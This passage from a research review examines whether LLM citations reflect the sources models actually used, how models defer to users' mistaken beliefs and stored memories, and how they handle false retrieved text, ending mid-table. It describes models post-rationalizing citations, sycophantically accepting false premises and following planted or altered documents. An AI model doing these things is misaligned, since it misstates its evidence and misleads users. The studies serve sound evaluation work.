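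Most citations meet the first condition. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most of the web addresses chatbots cited came from their search results. The models supplied others from memory and invented 1–2% of citations.

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the other two conditions with four ways a model could answer "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany.

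| What the model does | Page supports the answer | Page affected the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reads that Berlin is the capital, answers from that page and cites it | Yes | Yes |
| Uses a page that says Bonn is no longer the capital, and cites it | No | Yes |
| Answers from memory, then cites a page that says Berlin is the capital | Yes | No |
| Answers from memory, then cites a page that says Bonn is the capital | No | No |

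A support check catches the second and fourth cases. In the first and third, the reader sees the same answer with the same link, but only the first citation is faithful. Wallat and colleagues call the third case post-rationalization.

They also regard citations that a system adds after writing as unfaithful by design, but their definition doesn't quite imply this. If the model had documents while it wrote, a later step could still cite the page the model relied on, though nothing guarantees that it will.

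A model can only post-rationalize if it already has an answer, and models often do. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 36.65% of 3,869 search-agent test questions without retrieving anything, and Qwen3-32B answered 18.58%.

### Planting a cited phrase in another document

If citations are faithful, adding irrelevant text to the context shouldn't change them as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command-R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The experiment had four steps:

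1. Give the model a question from Natural Questions with five Wikipedia passages, and collect its cited answer.
2. Take a phrase that the model cited, typically about four tokens long, and append it to another document.
3. Ask the question again with the altered document in the context.
4. If the phrase reappears in the answer, check whether the model now cites the altered document for it.

For example, the model answered "Carl Weathers" when asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and cited two passages. The researchers then added a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, with "Carl Weathers" tacked onto the end. The model cited all three passages.

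| Document that received the phrase | Tests | Phrase reappeared | Altered document cited | Share of reappearances | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for another claim | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

Nixon's speech is no evidence about *Rocky*, so the model must have chosen that citation at least partly by matching words. But this doesn't show that the answer came from memory. A model could get the answer from the right passage and then choose its citations by searching for passages with the same words. Its original citations would meet all three conditions, even though the same method would also select bad ones.

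The 57% figure therefore measures how often a planted phrase attracted a citation in the condition where this happened most, not the share of all citations that are unfaithful. In the *Rocky* example, both original citations may have been faithful. The confusion starts in the paper's abstract, where Wallat and colleagues write that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the figure as a share of citations in current systems.

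The percentages also depend on which tests the researchers kept. They discarded about a third because the phrase didn't reappear, which left no matching claim to check. The answers that stayed the same may be the ones the model remembered best, so discarding the rest could have raised the percentages. The last column of the table shows the percentages with every test included.

The setup may have raised the rates too. Command-R+ is an older model, and the researchers ran a compressed version, with its parameters rounded to fit on a single graphics processor. It also cited an average of three documents per statement, so one more citation was a small change.

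A four-token phrase is clearly out of place in a speech by Nixon, but in a document on the right subject it may come close to stating the claim. Wallat and colleagues tested this by giving the model only the altered document. For the 273 relevant documents it had cited, the model produced the phrase again 57 times. When given only the originally cited documents, it did so 111 times. Most of the altered documents therefore didn't contain enough to produce the answer. But 111 is also surprisingly low, which suggests that the model's wording was unstable whenever its context changed.

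Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite a planted passage only by dropping the original one. On Natural Questions, planting the phrase in a relevant but uncited passage moved 14.0% of citations, far below the 57% for Command-R+. The rate for random passages was 10.8%, close to the earlier 12%. The one-citation rule may explain much of the difference for relevant passages, though the models also differed.

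Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The table shows how often planting a phrase in a relevant but uncited passage moved the citation.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
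| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The training didn't make citations detectably more faithful, which isn't surprising, since the rewards didn't depend on citations. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. The researchers also gave every model the same five passages, so the agents couldn't search as they normally would.

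The control in this experiment was weaker than it looks. None of the citations moved when the planted words were removed, but removing them restored the original text exactly. A better comparison would add four irrelevant words, to show how often any small edit moves a citation. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions, because they told the model to answer only from the passages and the altered one does contain the claim's words.

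van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found more direct evidence of word matching inside Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, and copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other. They then measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's state at the point where it gave the answer was not among the strongest influences.

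When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the components involved by 20%, more than 90% of missing citations appeared and the answers hardly changed. This suggests that the model can produce citations somewhat separately from answers. But they didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so the two processes may still overlap.

Researchers can test whether a document affected a model's answer by changing the document and seeing whether the answer changes. Some argue that inputs and outputs alone can't reveal faithfulness, because a model can write the same text from a document or from memory. This is true when there is only one answer to examine.

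### Removing a source

The simplest way to do this is to delete a source. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed an efficient version that scores every sentence in the context. They delete random sets of sentences and record how likely the model is to produce its original statement each time. They then fit a simple formula to the results:

log-odds of the original statement ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

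Here d is the number of sentences, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stays in the context and 0 if it is deleted. The weight wᵢ is the influence of sentence i, and b is the value with every sentence deleted. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). If keeping a sentence raises the probability of the statement from 50% to 90%, the log-odds rise from 0 to about 2.2, so the sentence gets a weight of about 2.2. Usually only a few sentences matter, so few deletions are needed. In one example, 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

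This method can find sources that a support check would miss. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, no source supports the claim, but deleting the sentence makes the model less likely to generate it.

*CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) tested newer models on questions that required facts from more than one passage. It removed one passage at a time from the model's context, where possible one that the model reported using. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 69% to 48%, and Qwen-3 8B's fell from 58.5% to 28.5%. Adding a second copy of the passage instead made almost no difference.

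The passages clearly mattered on average, but GPT-5.2 still answered nearly half the questions correctly after one was removed. It may have remembered the missing fact or found it in another passage. Removing a useful source can also make it look unimportant if another source can replace it. Jain and Vedam tested Qwen on 51 questions where the search had found at least two supporting passages. In seven cases, Qwen still answered correctly when either passage alone was removed, but answered incorrectly when both were.

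A model can also fail to cite sources that shaped its answer. In one example from *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026), a cited source had little influence, while seven uncited sources changed the output. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a document counts as influential if its score is above a minimum level and at least the median for that question. About half the documents will usually pass, however the model used them. Faizan and Alharthi also did not run the deletions on their full set of 7,405 questions, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is.

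Agents complicate these tests because one document can affect later searches. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) measures this effect by deleting one of the ten results at a single step and rerunning the agent from there, keeping everything before that step the same. It attributes any later difference to the missing document.

That attribution works only if the agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) recorded searches by a GPT-5.4 agent and had it write the final answer again from the same material. In 15% of cases, whether it cited a given page changed between identical runs. With a single rerun, random variation can therefore look like influence.

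Selvam and Ghosh also looked at pairs of pages that supported the same fact. Rewriting one page with headings and lists instead of plain prose raised its citations by an average of half a citation per answer, but didn't raise the total number of citations in the answer. The rewriting changed some wording as well as the layout, and its effect on whether the agent cited the page at all was uncertain. Still, the number of times an answer cites a page is a poor guide to how much the answer depended on it.

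### Changing a fact in the source

Another approach is to change a fact in the source instead of deleting it. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced a value in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the model again. If the model gave the false value, it had followed the passages. If it gave the original, it had answered from memory, because the original no longer appeared in any passage.

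| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage-based claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The models added citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the passages, so readers could infer almost nothing about where a claim came from by whether it had a citation. Larger Qwen models relied on memory more, but the largest tested had only 14 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to frontier models.

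The rates also depend on how implausible the false date was. The figures above come from shifting dates by 18 to 40 years. With shifts of 2 to 5 years, the rate was 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 8.5% for the largest one. With shifts of 120 to 200 years, the rates were 16.3% and 17.6%, respectively. If a model doesn't move a modern event into the nineteenth century, it may have processed the page but rejected the date as implausible, so the smallest shifts are probably the best guide to ordinary use.

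In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave the date in the passage, stated the date it remembered, and objected that the source seemed wrong. This is better than silently picking a value because it gives an honest account of the model's evidence. The 7-billion-parameter model responded this way once, and the smaller Qwen models never did.

The 7-billion-parameter model also often relied on the passage when it could have answered from memory. It could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases. Deleting the passage instead would often have left the original answer unchanged, because the model could fall back on memory. So the same citation can look faithful when the passage is altered but unfaithful when it is deleted. This may be why ContextCite was no better than chance at separating memory-based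 claims from passage-based ones (it scored 0.507, where chance is 0.5).

Abbas and colleagues also report that automatic support checks did no better than chance, and conclude that such checks can't detect the problem. They are right about ordinary pages, which can fully support an answer the model remembered. But their experiment isn't good evidence for this conclusion, because they had removed the original value from every passage. The cited pages no longer supported the remembered claims, and a good support checker should have detected the mismatch. The failure mainly shows that the checker was bad at comparing dates.

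Changing the source can also work as a test outside factual questions. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) altered the legal authority that a model named in its reasoning, to find cases where the authority is real and accurately described but the model's verdict doesn't depend on it.

### Whether support is enough

Someone who only wants to know the capital of Germany can reasonably ignore whether the cited page shaped the answer. If the page is reliable and names Berlin, it supports the claim equally well whether or not the model used it. A remembered answer with a matching page may even be slightly more trustworthy, since two sources agree, unless the model learned the answer from that same page.

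Abbas and colleagues disagree, arguing that a page that didn't produce a claim can't confirm it. That seems too strong, because a good page is still good evidence for what it states. The danger is that the model chose the page because it matched an answer the model would have given anyway. Suppose a search returns five pages about a bridge, and four give its opening year as 1931 and one as 1932. If the model would have answered 1932 without searching and cites only the page that matches, the citation passes a support check and the reader never learns about the other four. Faithfulness alone wouldn't prevent that omission, because a model could also get its answer from the 1932 page and faithfully cite only that page.

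Faithfulness matters more to someone who needs to know how a system will behave when its sources change. A company's assistant might answer questions from a staff handbook that gives employees 25 days of leave. If the model has learned 25 days as a common rule, its answers will be correct and well supported until the company changes the figure to 28, but it may then keep giving 25. A support check would catch the error only after the change, while testing the assistant with an altered copy of the handbook could reveal the problem beforehand.

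*The Deterministic Horizon* similarly argues that in regulatory compliance, trust depends on whether the answer would change if the cited document were unavailable. For the handbook, changing the text is a better test than deleting it, because a model that answers from memory when the handbook is missing might still follow it faithfully when it is there.

An unfaithful citation misstates what the model based its claim on only if the system presents the page as the claim's source, not just as a page that supports it. Wallat and colleagues propose that a system answering from memory should either omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source.

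Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, trained models to cite their own memory as well as documents. In one example, the question asks for the capital of the country where governments signed the Treaty on European Union. The model cites a document for the signing in the Netherlands and its own memory, with 80% confidence, for Amsterdam being the capital. Readers can see which part of the answer they need to check elsewhere. The study measured whether the references supported the answer and whether the confidence scores were accurate, but not whether each claim actually came from the source cited. A model could still cite a document for something it remembered.

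Automatic warnings are another option, but current detectors aren't accurate enough for most models. Abbas and colleagues tried to identify claims made from memory by comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages. If missing an unfaithful citation is c times as bad as wrongly flagging a faithful one, warnings help only when the share of flags that are right exceeds 1 / (1 + c). If the two errors are equally bad, more than half the flags must be right, but the best detector reached 45%. When a miss was three times as bad, warnings cut the weighted total of errors by 32% for the largest Qwen model, but by less than 8% for each of the other five models.

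## Does retrieval help a model resist the user's mistaken beliefs?

Without retrieval, a model can rely only on what it learned in training when it disagrees with a confident user. With retrieval, it can show the user a page that contradicts them, which should make disagreement easier and more useful. But a question based on a mistaken belief may retrieve pages that support that belief, and the model may then repeat the mistake with citations.

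The evidence is mixed. Models usually give more weight to a source that looks reliable than to a user's unsupported opinion. But some models search for whatever the user has suggested and never find the page that contradicts it, while others are hardly affected by the suggestion.

### How a mistaken question finds agreeing pages

*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wrongly believes that shark cartilage cures cancer and asks, "How does shark cartilage stop tumors?" If the model takes the question at face value, it will search for how the cartilage works instead of whether it works. The search system ranks pages by how closely they resemble the query, so a blog post about how cartilage starves tumors may rank above a page reporting that patients didn't benefit. The model then writes its answer with the question and the blog post in its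 context, both of which assume that the cartilage works. If it repeats the post accurately, the citation will pass a check of whether the source supports the claim.

The search may still turn up a correction if the mistaken belief is a famous myth, because pages that debunk it use the same words. A question about shark cartilage, for example, could easily return a refutation. Small mistakes, such as crediting a statistic to the wrong organisation, are probably more dangerous because nobody has written a page to correct them.

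Liu and colleagues rewrote 3,610 questions from Natural Questions to include a mistaken belief or an irrelevant remark. In one, the user calls Mount Everest the shortest peak in the Himalayas before asking how tall it is. With a standard search system, the accuracy of Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, fell from 45.8% to 39.5%. The drop is fairly small, but a third of the rewritten questions contained only an irrelevant remark. The mistakes also never changed the right answer, so a model could ignore them and still answer correctly.

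### News questions with a false detail

Suzgun and colleagues tested mistakes that did change the right answer. They took questions about four days of news from the BBC's US and Canada service and had Gemini 3 Flash alter one detail in each, such as who did something or when. They also added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". For example, one BBC article reported that, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked for the figure according to the Heritage Foundation and offered 53% as an option.

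The four chatbots in this test got 88–96% of ordinary questions right. With false details, they got 19–70% right.

| Chatbot | Correct answers, false premise | Pointed out or corrected the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

The researchers counted a chatbot as accepting a false premise unless it explicitly challenged the false detail in its reasoning. By that measure, Gemini 3 Pro accepted 20% of the false premises and GPT-5 accepted 64%.

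The chatbots that noticed the most false premises didn't give the most correct answers. Grok 4 answered at least 11 of the 100 questions correctly without challenging the premise, while Claude challenged the premise on at least 32 and still chose a wrong option. Suzgun and colleagues explain that Grok's searches often turned up the right information even when it hadn't noticed the false premise, whereas Claude noticed it but failed to find the right alternative or picked the wrong option anyway.

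The scoring may account for some of this. In both altered questions that the researchers print as examples, none of the first five options is true, so the only correct choice is the sixth, "Insufficient information to answer". A chatbot that explained that the 53% came from a different organisation, but then chose 53% as the closest match to what the user wanted to know, would score zero. A chatbot that chose the sixth option without explaining why would get full marks. For honesty, pointing out the error matters more than choosing the right option, and Claude and Gemini pointed it out far more often than GPT-5 did.

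Suzgun and colleagues call this sycophancy at the retrieval level, because the chatbot defers to the user's version of events and builds an answer around it. But the scores can't show whether the mistake affected the searches or only the writing. The researchers also didn't run the altered questions with search off, so the test can't show whether search made the chatbots more or less likely to accept a user's mistake. When Xie and colleagues tested models on unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, search made the models slightly less likely to abstain.

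The sample was also small and artificial. It covered four days of news in English, and one model wrote all the false details. With 100 questions per chatbot, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about 10 points. GPT-5 clearly did worse than Grok 4, but the difference between Gemini's 80% and Claude's 78% is too small to be meaningful. Suzgun and colleagues describe the results as suggestive, not as a measure of how often chatbots fail in everyday use. People's real mistakes may be easier to spot than ones a model wrote to be subtle.

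### Whether models believe the user or the source

A model might accept a false premise to please the user, or because it treats the user's words as evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tried to separate these explanations. They tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, on multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. They then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly, adding a sentence in favour of a wrong option.

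The researchers kept the wrong option the same and varied who supported it: the user ("I believe the answer is..."), a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, or several experts who agreed. In another version, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer.

All of these sources could make models abandon a correct answer, but models switched much more often for an apparently credible source, especially the lookup tool, than for the user. They also switched more often when the prompt gave the source a higher accuracy rate (20%, 50% or 90%). The user had slightly more influence than the friend, although neither offered any evidence.

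When the user and another source supported different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's, often by a large margin. This suggests that an accurate page can outweigh a user's mistaken belief. But every claim in this experiment was false, so the models were replacing correct answers with a source's false ones. If a mistaken question retrieves a page that shares the mistake, the model is likely to become more prone to accepting it.

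A user can also sway a model just by claiming that a source supports them. Most models switched to the wrong answer nearly as often when the user merely said the lookup tool had returned it as when the tool actually did. A user who misremembers a textbook could have much the same effect.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the models were seeking approval. They told a model either that the user would see its answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. The models understood the difference, because they answered questions about it and used it in a separate task where it affected their score.

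That is good evidence that models defer even when the user isn't watching. It doesn't rule out the usual explanation of sycophancy, that people reward agreeable answers during training, because a model that learned to agree with users from those rewards could do so whether or not anyone will see the answer.

The sources in these tests were also much simpler than retrieved pages. Each was a single sentence or tool result with no argument to assess. The model could reply only with the letter of an option, so it could not say that the textbook seemed to be wrong.

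### The cost of ignoring the user

If models treat users' opinions as weak evidence, making them less sycophantic could also make them less willing to accept good evidence. To test this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had first got wrong, which made up half of the set, and had the user or a reliable source suggest the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the reliable source's only 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5.

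The figures for users are not rates of error, since half of the suggestions were correct. A model that adopted only the correct ones would score 50%. Which model does better in practice depends on how often the people and pages that contradict it are right. Suppose a speaker disagrees with the model and is right with probability p, and that the model is right whenever the speaker is wrong. If the model adopts the speaker's answer at a rate a, regardless of whether it is true, then:

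change in correct answers per 100 disagreements = 100 × a × (2p − 1)

If users are right in 30% of disagreements and retrieved sources in 80%, then over 100 disagreements of each kind, Sonnet loses 31 correct answers by following users and gains 59 by following sources, for a net gain of 28. Opus loses 8 and gains 16, for a net gain of 8. If the sources are right only 60% of the time, Sonnet has a net loss of 12 correct answers and Opus a net loss of 3. A model that readily follows its sources gains more correct answers when retrieval is good and loses more when it is bad.

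Attempts to reduce sycophancy within a single model had a similar drawback. Shapira and colleagues tried warning models only about the user's opinions and, in open models, directly adjusting the model's internal state. Both methods also made the models less likely to follow reliable sources. The drop in sycophancy was closely correlated with the drop in following reliable sources, at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

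The researchers then looked for the cause inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 cases in which each model had given in to a user, and scored every weight, meaning every adjustable number, in the main parts of the model:

score(w) = average of −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

Here ℓ is the model's loss on the sycophantic reply, which is higher when the reply is less likely. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the weight w were set to zero. The model has billions of weights. The researchers protected those that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero.

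This had a surprisingly large effect. On new questions, Llama gave in to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Removing 1,000 similar weights at random changed almost nothing, and scores on most general tests stayed about the same. But the models also became less responsive to correct information. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it supported.

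| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source suggests the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the influence of mistaken users fell by 35%, but the influence of useful corrections fell more, by 53%. In Qwen, the influence of mistaken users fell by 42% and that of useful corrections by 25%. The tradeoff therefore varies between models, and it may be possible to reduce the influence of mistaken users more than that of useful corrections.

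Another test also suggests that the two behaviours are only partly linked. The researchers repeated the selection using only cases where the model had followed a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the behaviours share a mechanism, but most of the weights in each set were different.

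A simple instruction wasn't a reliable alternative. With one prompt against sycophancy, Llama gave in only 21.8% of the time, less often than with the weights removed, but its accuracy on a set of trivia questions fell from 62.4% to 37.2%. The same prompt hardly changed how often Qwen gave in.

### Where a wrong guess does its damage

Shapira and colleagues gave the models the evidence. In real use, a model has to find it, and a user's guess can interfere at several points. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tracked ten models as they searched small collections of invented documents. The models could search by keyword and open full documents, with a limit of eight actions.

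In one collection, the question was who wrote a fictional work called the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, and the correct answer was Dagny Vantiel. In some trials, the user said they thought it was Maren Corvane but weren't sure, and asked the model to check. Three documents supported each name, but first-hand records from the time favoured Vantiel. The models couldn't answer from memory because everything was fictional.

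The table shows how the wrong guess changed the share of trials in which the model answered correctly, found at least one document supporting the correct answer, and opened one. Xiao and Yu left out the tenth model, Fable 5, because too many of its responses were missing.

| Model | Answered correctly (points) | Found contrary evidence (points) | Opened contrary evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
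| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The two GPT models went wrong mostly in how they searched. When the user suggested the wrong name, the share of queries that included it rose from 14% to 79% for Luna and from 15% to 68% for Sol. Their searches then returned mostly documents that agreed with the user, as in the shark cartilage example. Qwen3-Next usually still found contrary evidence but often didn't open it.

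When the user suggested a wrong answer, MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku found and opened evidence against it about as often as when the user didn't, but they gave more wrong answers. After opening a document that supported the correct name, MiniMax gave the wrong name about 45% of the time if the user had suggested it, compared with 23% if the user hadn't, so better search results alone wouldn't fix the problem.

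The last three models lost no detectable accuracy, which is some of the best evidence that a model with access to documents can resist a mistaken user. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' suggestions in the test by Shapira and colleagues, but here it could look for evidence and explain its answer, and the user had asked it to check. Any of these differences could explain the change, as could the different questions. The contrast suggests that a model's tendency to give in to users when it has no documents is a poor guide to what it will do with a search tool.

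The order of results also mattered. In a separate test without a user's guess, Xiao and Yu gave models the same three documents on the first page of results but swapped the positions of the one supporting the right answer and the one supporting the wrong answer. Nine of ten models were more likely to adopt the wrong answer when the document supporting it came first, by 8 to 66 points. A user's wording could therefore do harm just by pushing a page that agrees with the user to the top, even when a better page is just below it.

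A user's wrong guess may do less harm in real searches. These collections had fewer than 30 documents, each typically under 20 words, and the search tool matched keywords, so a query with the wrong name returned documents containing that name. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they can't tell whether Luna was seeking confirmation or just copying the user's words. Correct guesses raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, so a model that ignored all users' suggestions would lose that gain.

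### Beliefs stored from earlier conversations

A user's mistake can also return later as a retrieved document. Many assistants now have a memory system that saves short notes from conversations and adds relevant ones to the context of later questions. This works much like web retrieval, except that the source is the user.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception related to one of 598 questions about science, medicine and morality. They then asked the model the question, giving it either the full earlier conversation or notes from one of three commercial memory systems. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without an earlier conversation.

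| Context | Science and medicine | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed an even larger change, from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. These figures come from the moral questions. The researchers chose dilemmas on which most people agree, but a model may treat a stored moral view as a preference to respect, which is less clearly a mistake than accepting a false medical claim. On science and medicine questions, the rate roughly tripled but stayed below 4%.

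The notes seem to cause trouble mainly because they tend to record what the user said and drop the assistant's corrections. With Mem0, the rate on the moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). When the user accepted the criticism, the rate fell to 6.9%, because the change of mind then appeared in the user's own words.

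Presenting text as a memory also gives it more influence. The rate on moral questions was 12.6% when the researchers put the whole conversation into a simple prompt, and 21.4% when they presented the same text as stored memories.

The researchers tried three remedies with Mem0. A warning that memories may contain misconceptions reduced the rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%. Including the assistant's side of the conversation in the notes reduced it to 20.3%, and replacing the notes with a summary of what both sides said reduced it to 12.8%. The summaries didn't harm the model's recall of facts from long conversations. But the rate with summaries was still about twice as high as with the full conversation, and Bensal and colleagues expect summaries to work less well as conversations accumulate and contradict each other.

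Memories, like users' guesses, help when they are correct. When the user's earlier statement was right, the memories led the model to correct 72–87% of its wrong answers on moral questions and 38–43% of those on science and medicine.

### Searching for evidence against the user

The simplest way to get a model to find contrary evidence is to tell it to look. In the trials with a wrong guess, Xiao and Yu told the model either to search for evidence against its leading answer or to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table shows the change in accuracy with each instruction.

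| Model | Search for contrary evidence (points) | Read both sides (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

Telling models to search for contrary evidence worked better than telling them to read both sides. That makes sense for the GPT models, since telling a model to read about every candidate helps little if it has seen only one. For Sol, the instruction to search recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the wrong guess. MiniMax got worse with both instructions, even though it opened contrary evidence more often. GLM-5 improved by 30 points while opening hardly any more contrary evidence. Finding evidence and using it well are separate abilities, and an instruction can improve one without improving the other.

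Liu and colleagues changed the search system instead of the instructions. They trained a reranker, a small model that reorders the pages a search has found, to prefer pages that lead to the right answer even when the user is mistaken. For training, they wrote five biased or distracting versions of each question and had a larger model answer each version using one page at a time. The page's score was the share of versions that the model answered correctly:

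score of a page = versions answered correctly with that page / all versions

With this reranker, Qwen-3-8B answered 52.6% of the biased test questions correctly, compared with 40.9% with a standard reranker. Much of that gain had little to do with bias. The new reranker chose better pages overall, which also raised accuracy on the original questions from 46.1% to 53.9%. The gain on biased questions was about 4 points larger.

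The reranker may also be limited to the kinds of mistakes it was trained on. The test questions contained the same three kinds as the training questions, though a different model wrote each set. When the researchers left questions with false premises out of the training, accuracy on such questions fell from 50.2% to 45.4%.

The scores were more useful for deciding when to abstain. When the system declined the 20% of biased questions with the lowest scores, its accuracy on the rest was 62.0%. Per 100 questions, that avoided about 17 wrong answers and lost about 3 correct ones. When it declined half the questions, accuracy rose to 78.0%, but it lost about 14 correct answers per 100 questions.

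A third approach is to draft an answer and then try to refute it. *FVA-RAG* (Ravishankara, 2025) retrieves documents and drafts an answer as usual, then writes new queries to find evidence against the draft. A separate model estimates the probability that each new passage contradicts the draft. If any passage reaches 50%, the system rewrites the answer using both sets of passages. Someone who asks about the health benefits of eating glass should then get an answer based on evidence that it is harmful, even if the first search returned satire.

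With GPT-4o, the system scored about 80% on the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, compared with 71–74% for versions of two earlier methods that check or correct retrieved evidence. In one comparison, it correctly answered 124 questions that the other method got wrong, but missed 60 that the other method got right.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from contrary evidence. Ravishankara ran the test with two fixed collections of web text, one of which contained more evidence against common misconceptions. The system rewrote more answers with that collection (29.3% compared with 24.5%), but its accuracy was almost the same, at 80.05% and 79.80%. The rewriting instructions also told the model to answer cautiously if the evidence was insufficient, and caution alone could have raised its score on TruthfulQA's questions. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the study had a single author.

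These methods were all tested mostly or entirely on cases where the user is wrong, which is where they look best. Xiao and Yu tested their instructions only on wrong guesses, and Liu and colleagues measured performance on neutral questions but not on questions from users with correct beliefs. A system that always searches for objections will usually find some, and it could persuade a user to give up a true belief. A fair test would give each system the same questions from users with correct and mistaken beliefs, and count both the correct beliefs it undermined and the mistakes it corrected.

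## What happens when the retrieved text is false or planted?

Retrieved pages can be wrong, and some people write them to mislead. A model that always follows its documents repeats their errors, but retrieval can't correct a model that always relies on its memory. In tests, models strongly favour their documents. They often replace a correct answer with a false one from a document, usually without mentioning the conflict. On the live web, AI search tools have repeated invented facts within days of publication, mostly on subjects with few other sources.

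### Choosing between memory and a document

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both kinds of failure in six models of the time. They collected more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage that gave the answer. They asked the models each question without the passage, with it, and with versions in which they had altered the answer by different amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with slightly, significantly or comically different ones. For example, Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

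The table covers cases where only the model's own answer was right and cases where only the passage was right. The remaining answers matched neither or, in the last column, repeated the model's original mistake.

| Model | Dropped its right answer for the passage's false one | Kept its right answer | Adopted the passage's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
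| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
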